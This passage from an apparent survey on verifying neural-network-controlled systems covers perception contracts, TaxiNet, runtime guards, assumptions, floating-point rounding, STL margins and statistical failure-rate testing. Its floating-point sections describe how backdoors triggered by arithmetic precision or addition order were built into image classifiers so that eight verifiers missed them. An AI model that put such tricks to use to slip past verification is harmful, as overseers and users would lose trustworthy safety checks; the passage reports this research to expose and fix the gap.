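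The gap also affects the verifier's answers. In their example, an input can only be "yes" or "no", which the program represents as 1 and 0. Checking every combination is slow when there are many such inputs, since 20 of them have about a million combinations. Users therefore usually let each input take any value from 0 to 1. If the verifier proves the property for this whole range, the proof covers both 0 and 1. But it may also return a counterexample where an input is 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

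Of the tools Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap. Its users write the solution property and the two conversions in one language. Vehicle translates these into queries for a network verifier and into Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, where users can prove properties of the rest of the program.

For a camera, the function e would have to start from the street, and no formal account exists of how a street becomes pixels. In simpler cases, researchers can supply one. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mapping from a system's state to its images, with bounds on the result. It models uncertainty about what the camera sees as geometric changes to the image, and can then use verification tools designed for controllers that receive the state directly. The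 paper demonstrates this on benchmark control problems, which are much simpler than traffic.

### Perception contracts

Another option is to specify only how far the perception system's output may be from the truth, without describing the images. A *perception contract* M maps each true state x of the system to the set M(x) of acceptable outputs. In the braking example, if the obstacle is d metres away, M(x) could contain every reported distance from 0 to 1.1d.

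The proof also needs an *invariant* R, which is a set of safe states that the system should never leave. For the car, R could contain every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. The contract must meet two conditions:

- *Conformance:* in every state x in R, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the real output belongs to M(x).
- *Correctness:* in every state x in R, whichever output from M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

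If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, it stays in R. Ordinary verification tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the physics, while conformance involves the camera, the network and the world.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) builds such contracts from data. One of the systems it studies keeps a simulated electric vehicle in its lane. The perception system uses a network called LaneNet to find the lane markings, and estimates the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. It is unsafe for the vehicle to leave the lane, defined as being more than 2 m from the centre.

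They divide the states into regions. For each region, they run the perception system on many images with known true values and fit a linear formula for its typical output. They then calculate how far the output can be from this typical value before the controller could make the vehicle leave the invariant. The contract allows any output within that distance.

In the braking example, suppose the controller brakes at a reported 40.7 m and the detector typically overstates distances by 5%. The detector then typically reports an obstacle 37 m away as 38.85 m away. Reports above 40.7 m would be dangerous at this distance, so the contract allows an error of up to 1.85 m around the typical report.

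The size of the permitted error therefore comes from the safety requirement, not from the detector's actual errors. This makes the contract correct by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also confirm the contract with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, because the code on a vehicle can differ from the equations. For example, their steering formula contains a division, which C programmers usually replace with a function that can handle division by zero.

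Hsieh and colleagues measure how often the real output falls within the contract rather than proving conformance, which they consider hard if not impossible. The share exceeded 90% in some cases with smaller regions, a narrower range of environments or a different invariant, but the match was poor in other parts of the state space. They warn against reading the share as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because nobody knows how the sampled conditions relate to those on real roads.

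### TaxiNet and a table of errors

A set-valued contract treats every output outside the set as a failure, however rare. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead uses probabilities to analyse TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. The industrial partner supplied two system-level properties: the aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centre line, and never point more than 35° away from it.

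Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of errors, which they measured on 11,108 images with known answers. They sorted the headings into "straight", "left" and "right". When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet answered "straight" for 67.5% of images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%. They made a similar table for position, and TaxiNet put the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line for only eight images.

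At each step of the model, the network's answer is a random draw from these tables. The controller acts on it and the aircraft moves. PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models, calculates the chance that the aircraft breaks one of the limits within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, since the size of the network no longer affects the calculation.

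The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published model. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead has a 27% chance of making a needless right turn, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left. Once it is pointing right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again because of another wrong answer. The model counts the second turn as exceeding 35°, so the chance of a violation by this route is about 1%. The model is too coarse for this to be a prediction about real aircraft, since it treats two turns in the same direction as a violation.

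The researchers also added a guard that rejects an image if the activity of certain neurons matches a pattern associated with large errors. The system then takes another picture, and stops if too many images in a row are rejected. About 82% of the images passed. TaxiNet's accuracy for headings was 76% on these images, compared with 70% on all images. The guard also reduced the calculated chance of breaking either limit.

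The model draws an error at each step independently of earlier steps. But real errors tend to persist, since a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. The calculation also assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change.

TaxiNet's errors depend so much on the light that a single table combining bright and dark images would not describe either accurately. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) has a separate table for each. In the bright images of an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the right answer 964 times, and the most common wrong answer in the published extract appeared 44 times. In the dark images, it gave the right answer 499 times and one particular wrong answer 621 times.

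### Correcting perception while the car is driving

A perception contract gives the acceptable outputs for a known state, but a car on the road has only the output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. The method finds all the states that could have produced a given output, chooses the most dangerous one, and has the controller act as if the car were in that state. For example, if a detector that can overstate distances by up to 10% reports an obstacle at 44 m, the obstacle may be only 40 m away, so the controller acts on 40 m.

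Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if the controller is safe when perception is perfect, the true state is always among the states the method considers, and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The last condition is natural for braking but less obvious for steering, because the right correction at the left edge of a lane could be the wrong one near the right edge.

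The reversed contract is a Bayesian neural network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. The network's weights are partly random, so running it repeatedly on the same input gives a range of possible states.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that followed another vehicle and kept to its lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%). In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the method didn't make the car safe simply by stopping it. The researchers chose the five kinds of bad weather to be extreme, so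 these figures don't describe ordinary driving.

In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the range that the Bayesian network gave. On data the network had not seen, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires that it always does. If errors were independent, the chance of 50 observations without an error would be about 1%. The proof therefore probably doesn't apply to many of the 33 successes, which are good experimental results but not verified ones.

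The results also depended heavily on the controller. All three controllers used the same perception system and correction, but one accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another had none. A controller that tolerates occasional contract violations may be as useful as a more accurate contract.

### Asking as little as possible of the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would rely less on the network from the start. Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore prefer to surround a learned component with *guards*, simpler systems that check its behaviour during operation and intervene when necessary. If conventional engineering can establish that the guard works, the safety argument needs few or no assumptions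 about the network.

This works well when the guard doesn't have to interpret the world. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain region of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can take over. The specification is the boundary of that region, and the network that normally flies the aircraft can be arbitrarily complicated.

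A guard for a car needs the positions of the other road users. If it checks the car's planned actions against the main network's model of the surroundings, it will miss any pedestrian that the network missed. If the guard has its own learned perception, its reliability is also in doubt. Miao and colleagues' correction is a guard of this second kind, since it depends on a Bayesian neural network. So is the TaxiNet guard, whose rules come from the neurons of the network it checks.

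A conventional emergency braking system avoids this problem, since it could apply the 37 m rule using a distance sensor and simple code. Bloomfield and Rushby give several reasons why this isn't enough. Forward collisions are only one hazard among many, and they cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. False alarms are also a problem, because sudden braking is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. And the guard still has to distinguish which sensor readings are obstacles.

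They also mention the counterargument that a car has few options in the last second before an accident, essentially braking or swerving, however many ways the accident can begin. A set of simple guards might therefore be enough, if engineers could show that the guards always choose the right response.

Their compromise is modelled on nuclear power stations, which have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a simple, highly reliable system that shuts it down. In a car, the first two could use machine learning and the third could be conventional emergency braking. The second system would make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, but perhaps not as rare as people hope, because two separately developed networks can fail in the same difficult situation.

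Bloomfield and Rushby are unconvinced by perception contracts so far. They acknowledge the work on detecting lanes, but point out that conventional software can also do this, though that software may be hard to verify too. They conclude that trustworthy perception is not yet an adequate basis for safety.

Their account of a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 also shows how a derived requirement can leave out something important. An Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from "vehicle" to "other" and back, and later to "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path. This detector might still have satisfied a contract about missed pictures and errors in distance, like the one for the braking example. That contract ignores the type of object,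 which is correct for a controller that brakes for everything. The Uber software used the type to predict movement, so it also needed either a requirement that the detector's classification remain stable or a tracker that could work without a stable classification.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect most real systems to need both approaches. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle's developers verified properties of the networks that interpret sonar data, analysed parts of the complete system, and added monitoring during operation. The report also calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

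Sometimes designers can avoid the problem by changing what the system does. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians. Giving the bus its own track removes that need and lets conventional engineering establish its safety, but the bus can then go only where there is track.

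## What the verdict takes for granted: environment, data and arithmetic

The braking calculation assumed that the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second. On a wet road they might slow it by only 4. If the decision to brake came 37 m from an obstacle, a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit the obstacle at 13.6 m/s, or about 49 km/h. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only roads where the brakes achieve 8 m/s every second.

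Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the role of such assumptions as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model that the verifier analysed, and x is the data and other material that engineers used to build it. The real system is w and its surroundings are e. The assumptions A may concern any of these four, so u stands for all of them together. Ĝ is the property proved of the model, and G is the matching property of the real system. If the proof is correct and the assumptions are true, the real system has G. If an assumption is false, the proof is no longer a reason to expect G, though G may still hold. The car on the wet road may still stop in time, perhaps because it is moving slowly.

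Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of software-controlled machines. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical models and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. One proof that does include a sensing assumption, by Yang and Ozay in 2021, assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. Assumptions about neural networks were rare. Li and colleagues caution that page limits and writing habits may explain some of these gaps. Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states, just as the braking proof covers only cars that start more than 39 m from the obstacle.

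### Environment models that allow too much or too little

Suppose the environment model for emergency braking lets an obstacle appear at any distance and at any time. This covers everything that could happen on a real road, so a yes would be a very strong guarantee. But the verifier will return no, with a counterexample in which an obstacle appears 5 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, too close for any controller to prevent a collision.

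Seshia and colleagues explain that such generous models have worked well for device drivers and cache protocols, which have a well-defined interface with their surroundings. In city traffic, they expect these models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

Engineers can get rid of false alarms by restricting the model, but each restriction also removes cases from the proof. If every obstacle in the model is stationary, the proof does not cover a car that pulls in ahead and brakes. In the worst case, the restrictions contradict each other. Suppose one engineer specifies that obstacles appear only beyond 50 m, and another that the model contains only objects within the sensor's range of 45 m. No obstacle can then appear, so the verifier will confirm that the car never hits one, even if the car has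 no brakes. Engineers can check for this by asking the verifier to prove that no obstacle ever appears. If the proof succeeds, the model contains no obstacles.

An assumption can also be consistent but unreasonable, such as the assumption that no children cross the road. Seshia and colleagues propose looking for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but engineers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to check or to explain to a human operator. An assumption about fog can meet these criteria because a car can measure visibility and refuse to drive when it is too low. The assumption about children is unsuitable because it is false on most roads and the car could check it only with a child detector, whose reliability is in doubt.

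### Checking assumptions during operation

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists several kinds of assumption that a runtime monitor can check, including contract assumptions, limits on uncertainty, and the system's intended operating conditions. The monitor marks the limit beyond which the learned controller's behaviour requires intervention, but it doesn't choose the controller's actions.

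*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. For the wet road, the signal could be an estimate of the tyres' grip, the threshold the grip needed to brake at 8 m/s², and the response slowing to 14 m/s. At that speed, even if the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car travels 7 m before they take hold and another 24.5 m before it stops. With a 2 m margin, the total is 33.5 m, which is less than 37 m.

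The difficult part is detecting the problem in time. If the car can measure its grip only by braking hard, it will detect the wet road too late to slow down. Monitors can also fail because their information is out of date, their thresholds are wrong, or they produce more alerts than people can handle. A proof that relies on a monitor therefore holds only if the monitor works.

A proof doesn't automatically apply again when a failed assumption is restored. If the road dries while the car is 20 m from an obstacle and still travelling at 20 m/s, the proof doesn't guarantee a safe stop from that state.

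*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives the example of a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes. A *barrier certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state of the system, and its properties imply that the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. A barrier trained in simulation can guarantee this only for the movements that the simulation assumes. If the environment is random, retraining the barrier on counterexamples does not guarantee that the new one is valid everywhere. The paper therefore proposes monitoring the certificate during operation, with an alarm that triggers an intervention, instead of verifying it completely.

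### Which data the proof is about

If the data assumptions D take the form of probability distributions, which describe how often different inputs occur, someone has to decide which distributions the proof should cover. Wing doesn't want the proof to cover all of them, since a model is meant to work only on those that real-world phenomena produce.

Requiring a property to hold for every distribution would be too strict. Suppose a detector must miss at most 3% of pedestrians. If it misses the pedestrian in any image, its miss rate is 100% on a distribution that contains only that image. It could therefore satisfy the property for every distribution only by never missing a pedestrian.

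A single distribution would be too narrow, because conditions change. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If a fraction p of the pedestrians appear at night, it misses (1 + 9p)% overall, which is at most 3% as long as p is no more than 2/9, or about 22%. The property holds for this class of distributions, but a taxi company that works mainly at night would be outside it. The calculation also assumes that future nights are like the ones in the test data. Wing's example is a recruiting tool that is trained on one population of applicants and should also be fair to similar future populations. This requires a formal definition of "similar".

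Specifying unseen data can also be circular. Engineers need assumptions to describe it, and Wing asks whether these would be the same assumptions they used to build the model. For example, a team might think of pedestrians as people standing or walking, train the detector on images of such people, and describe future inputs in the same way. The proof may succeed even though both the training data and the specification omit someone who has fallen over in the road.

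Wing compares this with the older problem of trusting the environment model and the property, and suggests two solutions. One is to check the data specification by a different method from the one used to build the model, such as the statistical tools for judging whether a model fits its data. The other is to start with a specification simple enough to inspect by hand, then refine it, changing the data specification, the model or the property as needed. Both could help the imaginary team, but only if somebody looks at data the team did not think to collect, or notices during the inspection that the specification omits people who have fallen over.

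### Why "inputs met in use" has no exact definition

Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour from a network outside the *data manifold*, the set of inputs it will actually meet. But they point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this set. For a car's street camera, it depends on where the car goes, what people wear, how dirty the lens gets and what manufacturers will sell next year.

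Specifications therefore usually approximate the set with small regions around the training examples. These regions can miss nearly every input that matters, as in the handwritten digits example. Allowing every possible grid of pixels is too broad, since the verifier can then return a counterexample that looks like static. The same dilemma arises with environment models.

Many statistical guarantees depend on the assumption that inputs during operation follow the same distribution as the data collected beforehand. Li and colleagues count this as a proper assumption because tests for distribution shift can refute it. However, these tests can detect a change only after a number of new inputs, and the system may already be making mistakes by then.

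### How the order of addition changes the answer

Most neural network verifiers treat the numbers in a network as real numbers, with unlimited precision. Computers normally use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, it contains only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. As a result:

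(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both answers would be 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. A layer of a neural network adds hundreds of terms, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. *TAO* (2025) adds that results vary because software merges operations and schedules parallel work differently.

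Two research groups showed in 2021 that rounding can make verdicts wrong. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs almost exactly ε away from the point where a network's label changes, so that a rounding error could change the outcome. They found inputs that a verifier had certified as robust although the running network gave a nearby input a different label. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered. They exploited rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations so that it failed to detect the backdoor.

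### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors triggered by the computer that runs the network, whatever the input. They added neurons to a digit-recognition network, one of which calculates ω + 1 − ω for a large number ω. With ω = 2²⁴, the result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and this determines whether the other added neurons change the network's output labels. One such network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

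Other backdoors were triggered by the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, one network classified 98.11% of the images correctly when it received ten at a time, but 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed both the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition. In the latter, a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. The result is 512 in the usual order, but if 2⁵³ is added first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. This backdoor could be triggered in principle, but none of the eight computing environments they tried used an order that does so.

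More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the running network would still round its numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier can give reliable bounds if the computer always does its arithmetic in the same order and the verifier follows that order and the same rounding rules. This requires knowing how the hardware orders and rounds its calculations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used specially designed tests to work out how several NVIDIA graphics processors round and add numbers when they multiply matrices, which made it possible to reproduce the results exactly on an ordinary processor.

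### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

An attacker designed the networks above, at least in the scenario. To see how far the problem extends to ordinary ones, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It certifies an input if

m > L × ε

where m is the winning label's lead over any other label, and L is a limit on how much that lead can change per unit of change in the input. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding. But its proof is about a network that also uses exact arithmetic.

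Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search of ordinary digital images found none. The rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most images pass the test by a wide margin. These results are reassuring, but the certifier does not check how large the errors are.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But in the 32-bit format, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found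 another image within the permitted distance that got a different label, so those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. All three counts are minimums, because the search could have missed some.

The fix is to require that m exceed L × ε plus a proven bound on the rounding error. This bound must hold for the input being certified and for every input within ε of it. Choosing a larger L wouldn't work, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

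The stricter test lowered the share of digit images certified only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the share fell much further, from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors beforehand raised it to 32.95%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the stricter test did not lower the share. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certified no images, which is a problem because specialised AI hardware often uses 16 or even 8 bits.

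### Verifying the code that runs

Another approach is to turn the network into an ordinary program and use a software verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can make even small functions behave unexpectedly. The function x/(1 + |x|), a faster-to-compute replacement for the S-shaped sigmoid functions that some networks use, never decreases as x grows if the arithmetic is exact. In 32-bit arithmetic, it can decrease, giving 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003.

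*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight software verifiers on 912 problems written in C. The problems range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each verifier had 15 minutes per problem. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most right verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 right verdicts and no wrong ones. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 problems about networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, and it solved 80.

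Tools that reason about the arithmetic the software actually performs can handle only small networks, and most of the tools that can handle larger ones assume idealised arithmetic. Progress on the first kind of tool has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114 problems.

Networks that use whole numbers avoid part of the difficulty, because adding whole numbers in a different order gives the same result as long as the totals stay within range. Cordeiro and colleagues note that these networks need different verification methods from the mainstream ones, and that converting a network to whole numbers can reduce its accuracy.

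### Which network the verifier checked

A typical network exists in at least three versions: the one engineers trained, the file they exported for the verifier, and the code that runs on the device. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *implementation gap* for the difference between what the tools verify and what runs. Most research papers assume that a proof about the exported file also applies to the original network.

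The usual file format is ONNX, which describes a network as a series of standard operations. The conversion is largely manual, and nobody verifies it. The documentation for convolution, an operation central to image recognition, says only that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". VNN-LIB 2.0, a language for writing properties of networks, fixes the numeric types, but an ONNX file doesn't specify the order of additions. The software that runs the file may also merge layers or choose among several convolution algorithms to save time.

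Counterexamples can also disappear during conversion. The researchers who tested the software verifiers translated competition networks into C and rechecked 208 problems for which other tools had found counterexamples. For two of these problems, none of the known counterexamples still broke the property.

Retraining produces a new network, to which the old verdict doesn't apply. Even a very small change in one weight can make a verified property fail. The network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) satisfies y ≤ 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but if retraining changes the first weight from 1 to 1.01, the output for the input (1, 0) becomes 1.01. Even repeating the same training run may produce a different network, because training involves random choices and depends on the platform. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same run on different platforms led to accuracies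 that differed by 2.9%.

If engineers update a network only occasionally, they can run the verifier again after each update, which is quick if the network is small. A system that keeps learning during operation is harder to verify. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either account for all later changes in advance or continue as the system learns.

### What to report about the basis

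Murray's paper is a good model for reporting what a proof depends on. It states that the proof assistant Rocq checked every numbered result, and it lists the axioms the proof adds. It also states that nobody has formally verified the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python, and explains how Murray tested it. The results cover standard rounding, and Murray avoided running the 32-bit networks in TensorFlow because it replaces some very small numbers with zero.

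Li and colleagues recommend that reports also describe the starting states, the limits on sensor errors and delays, the relevant properties of the neural network, and the sources of randomness. For the small network that decides when to brake, a report might include:

| Part of the basis | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | A digital fingerprint of the exact file, and the software that converts and runs it |
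| Starting states | More than 39 m from the obstacle, at no more than 20 m/s |
| Environment | Stationary obstacles; brakes that take hold within 0.5 s and achieve at least 8 m/s² |
| Sensor | An accurate distance ten times a second, with no missing readings |
| Data | Every speed up to 20 m/s and every distance up to 39 m, however rare |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit numbers, with a fixed order of addition |
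| Tools | The verifier and compiler, and whether a separate program checked the proof |
| Monitoring | Tyre grip; the car slows to 14 m/s if it is too low |

Li and colleagues also ask for a brief sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes when an assumption is slightly wrong. For this car, the weak point is the assumption about the brakes. Because the car moves up to 2 m between readings, it may be only just over 37 m from the obstacle when it decides to brake. If the brakes achieve 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, the car stops about 30 cm from the obstacle instead of 2 m. At 7 m/s², it hits the obstacle.

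## Properties that need only hold with some probability or by some margin

Katz and colleagues showed that 35 ACAS Xu networks violate property 2, which concerns the score for "clear of conflict", but some violate it far more often than others. If all the inputs the property covers are equally likely, one network violates it on 2.20% of them and another on 0.15%, according to figures in Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

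People expect many learned components to make some mistakes, so a yes-or-no answer about whether a property always holds is a poor way to assess them. Every pedestrian detector will miss someone in some image, so no verifier is needed to show that the property "it finds every pedestrian" is false. A counterexample confirms this but doesn't distinguish a detector that misses one person in ten from one that misses one in a million.

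Engineers can instead measure how far a run is from violating a property, or limit how often violations happen.

### Measuring the margin

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speeds and distances. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a graded meaning, which is a number called the margin here. *Space robustness*, the classical version described in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), has simple rules:

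- The margin of a comparison such as "distance > 2" is the distance minus 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period. "Eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the property is "always more than 2 m away" and the measured distances are 5, 3.1 and 2.4 m. The margins at the three moments are 3, 1.1 and 0.4 m, and the margin of the whole run is the smallest of these, 0.4 m. If the last distance were 1.9 m, the margin of the run would be −0.1 m. A run satisfies the property if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative.

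The margin also shows how much error the verdict can tolerate. If every reading is within 0.3 m of the truth, the car was more than 2 m away at all three moments, though it may have been closer between them. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes that these rules can understate the change needed to reverse a verdict. For example, "distance > 2 or distance ≤ 2" is always true, but its margin at 2.4 m is only 0.4 m.

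Researchers usually call this number "robustness", but it differs from the local robustness of a neural network. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) calls it the "STL satisfaction value" to avoid a similar confusion.

Margins help improve a system. In the robot paper, one movement has a margin of 0.1, and another has −0.05 because it enters a region the robot should avoid. A program can adjust the second movement step by step and check whether the margin rises, whereas a result of "false" wouldn't show whether an adjustment had brought the movement closer to satisfying the property. A search for counterexamples can try to lower the margin.

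However, a margin can depend on the choice of units. The braking formula requires a moving car to be more than 2 m from any object. This is equivalent to "the car is not moving, or the distance is more than 2 m", so its margin is the larger of −speed and distance − 2. At 0.1 m/s and 1.8 m, these are −0.1 and −0.2, so the margin is −0.1. With the speed in km/h, they are −0.36 and −0.2, so the margin doubles to −0.2 even though the car's speed and distance are the same.

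Researchers have extended margins to more expressive languages. One property in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) is that a signal settles, which means that it stays within 0.5 of some constant value for 8 time units, starting soon enough after a given moment. Each 8-unit window has a margin of 0.5 − ½(max − min), and the property's margin is the largest among the windows that start soon enough. If the signal ranges from 3.0 to 3.6 in the window with the largest margin, the property's margin is 0.2.

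### How many samples a failure rate requires

A margin describes one run. For a component that sometimes fails, the usual claim is "the property fails with probability at most p, with confidence c". Suppose engineers draw n independent samples and find no failures. If the true failure probability were more than p, the chance of this result would be less than (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

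(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001, this gives 29,956 samples. For small p, n = 3/p is a good approximation. If one of the samples fails, the engineers need about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

The 95% means that a component with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It is not the probability that the component is good enough.

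Aviation demands much lower failure rates. Guidance from the American regulator, the FAA (*AC 25.1309-1A*, 1988), calls for designs that make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable". Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, puts this at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the number to a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

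By the same calculation, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish such rates. They reach the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software. A program and its backup that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but that independence is an assumption. The same arithmetic applies to proposals, covered in a later section, to limit the probability of harm from advanced AI.

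Manufacturers do far less testing than this before an aircraft enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that a new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime. At 95% confidence, 1,000 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per flight. The paper argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence that the software will be safe for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. The argument also relies on evidence from the software's development that it probably contains no faults. Such evidence is much harder to produce for a neural network trained to recognise objects.

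### Combining road tests with earlier evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as they are takes about 275 million miles without a fatality. Earlier evidence can change this number. For example, engineers might already be 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because they have verified a simple emergency system that can stop it.

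This belief leaves open how dangerous the car is if it misses the goal, so Zhao and colleagues assume the case that gives the lowest final confidence. If there are no fatalities, this is the case where the car's fatality rate is either ε, just meeting the goal, or p, only just worse than a human driver. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of ε. Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies them by about e^(n(p − ε)), since a safer car is more likely to do so. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. Engineers who are only 10% sure at the start have odds of 1 to 9 and need a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

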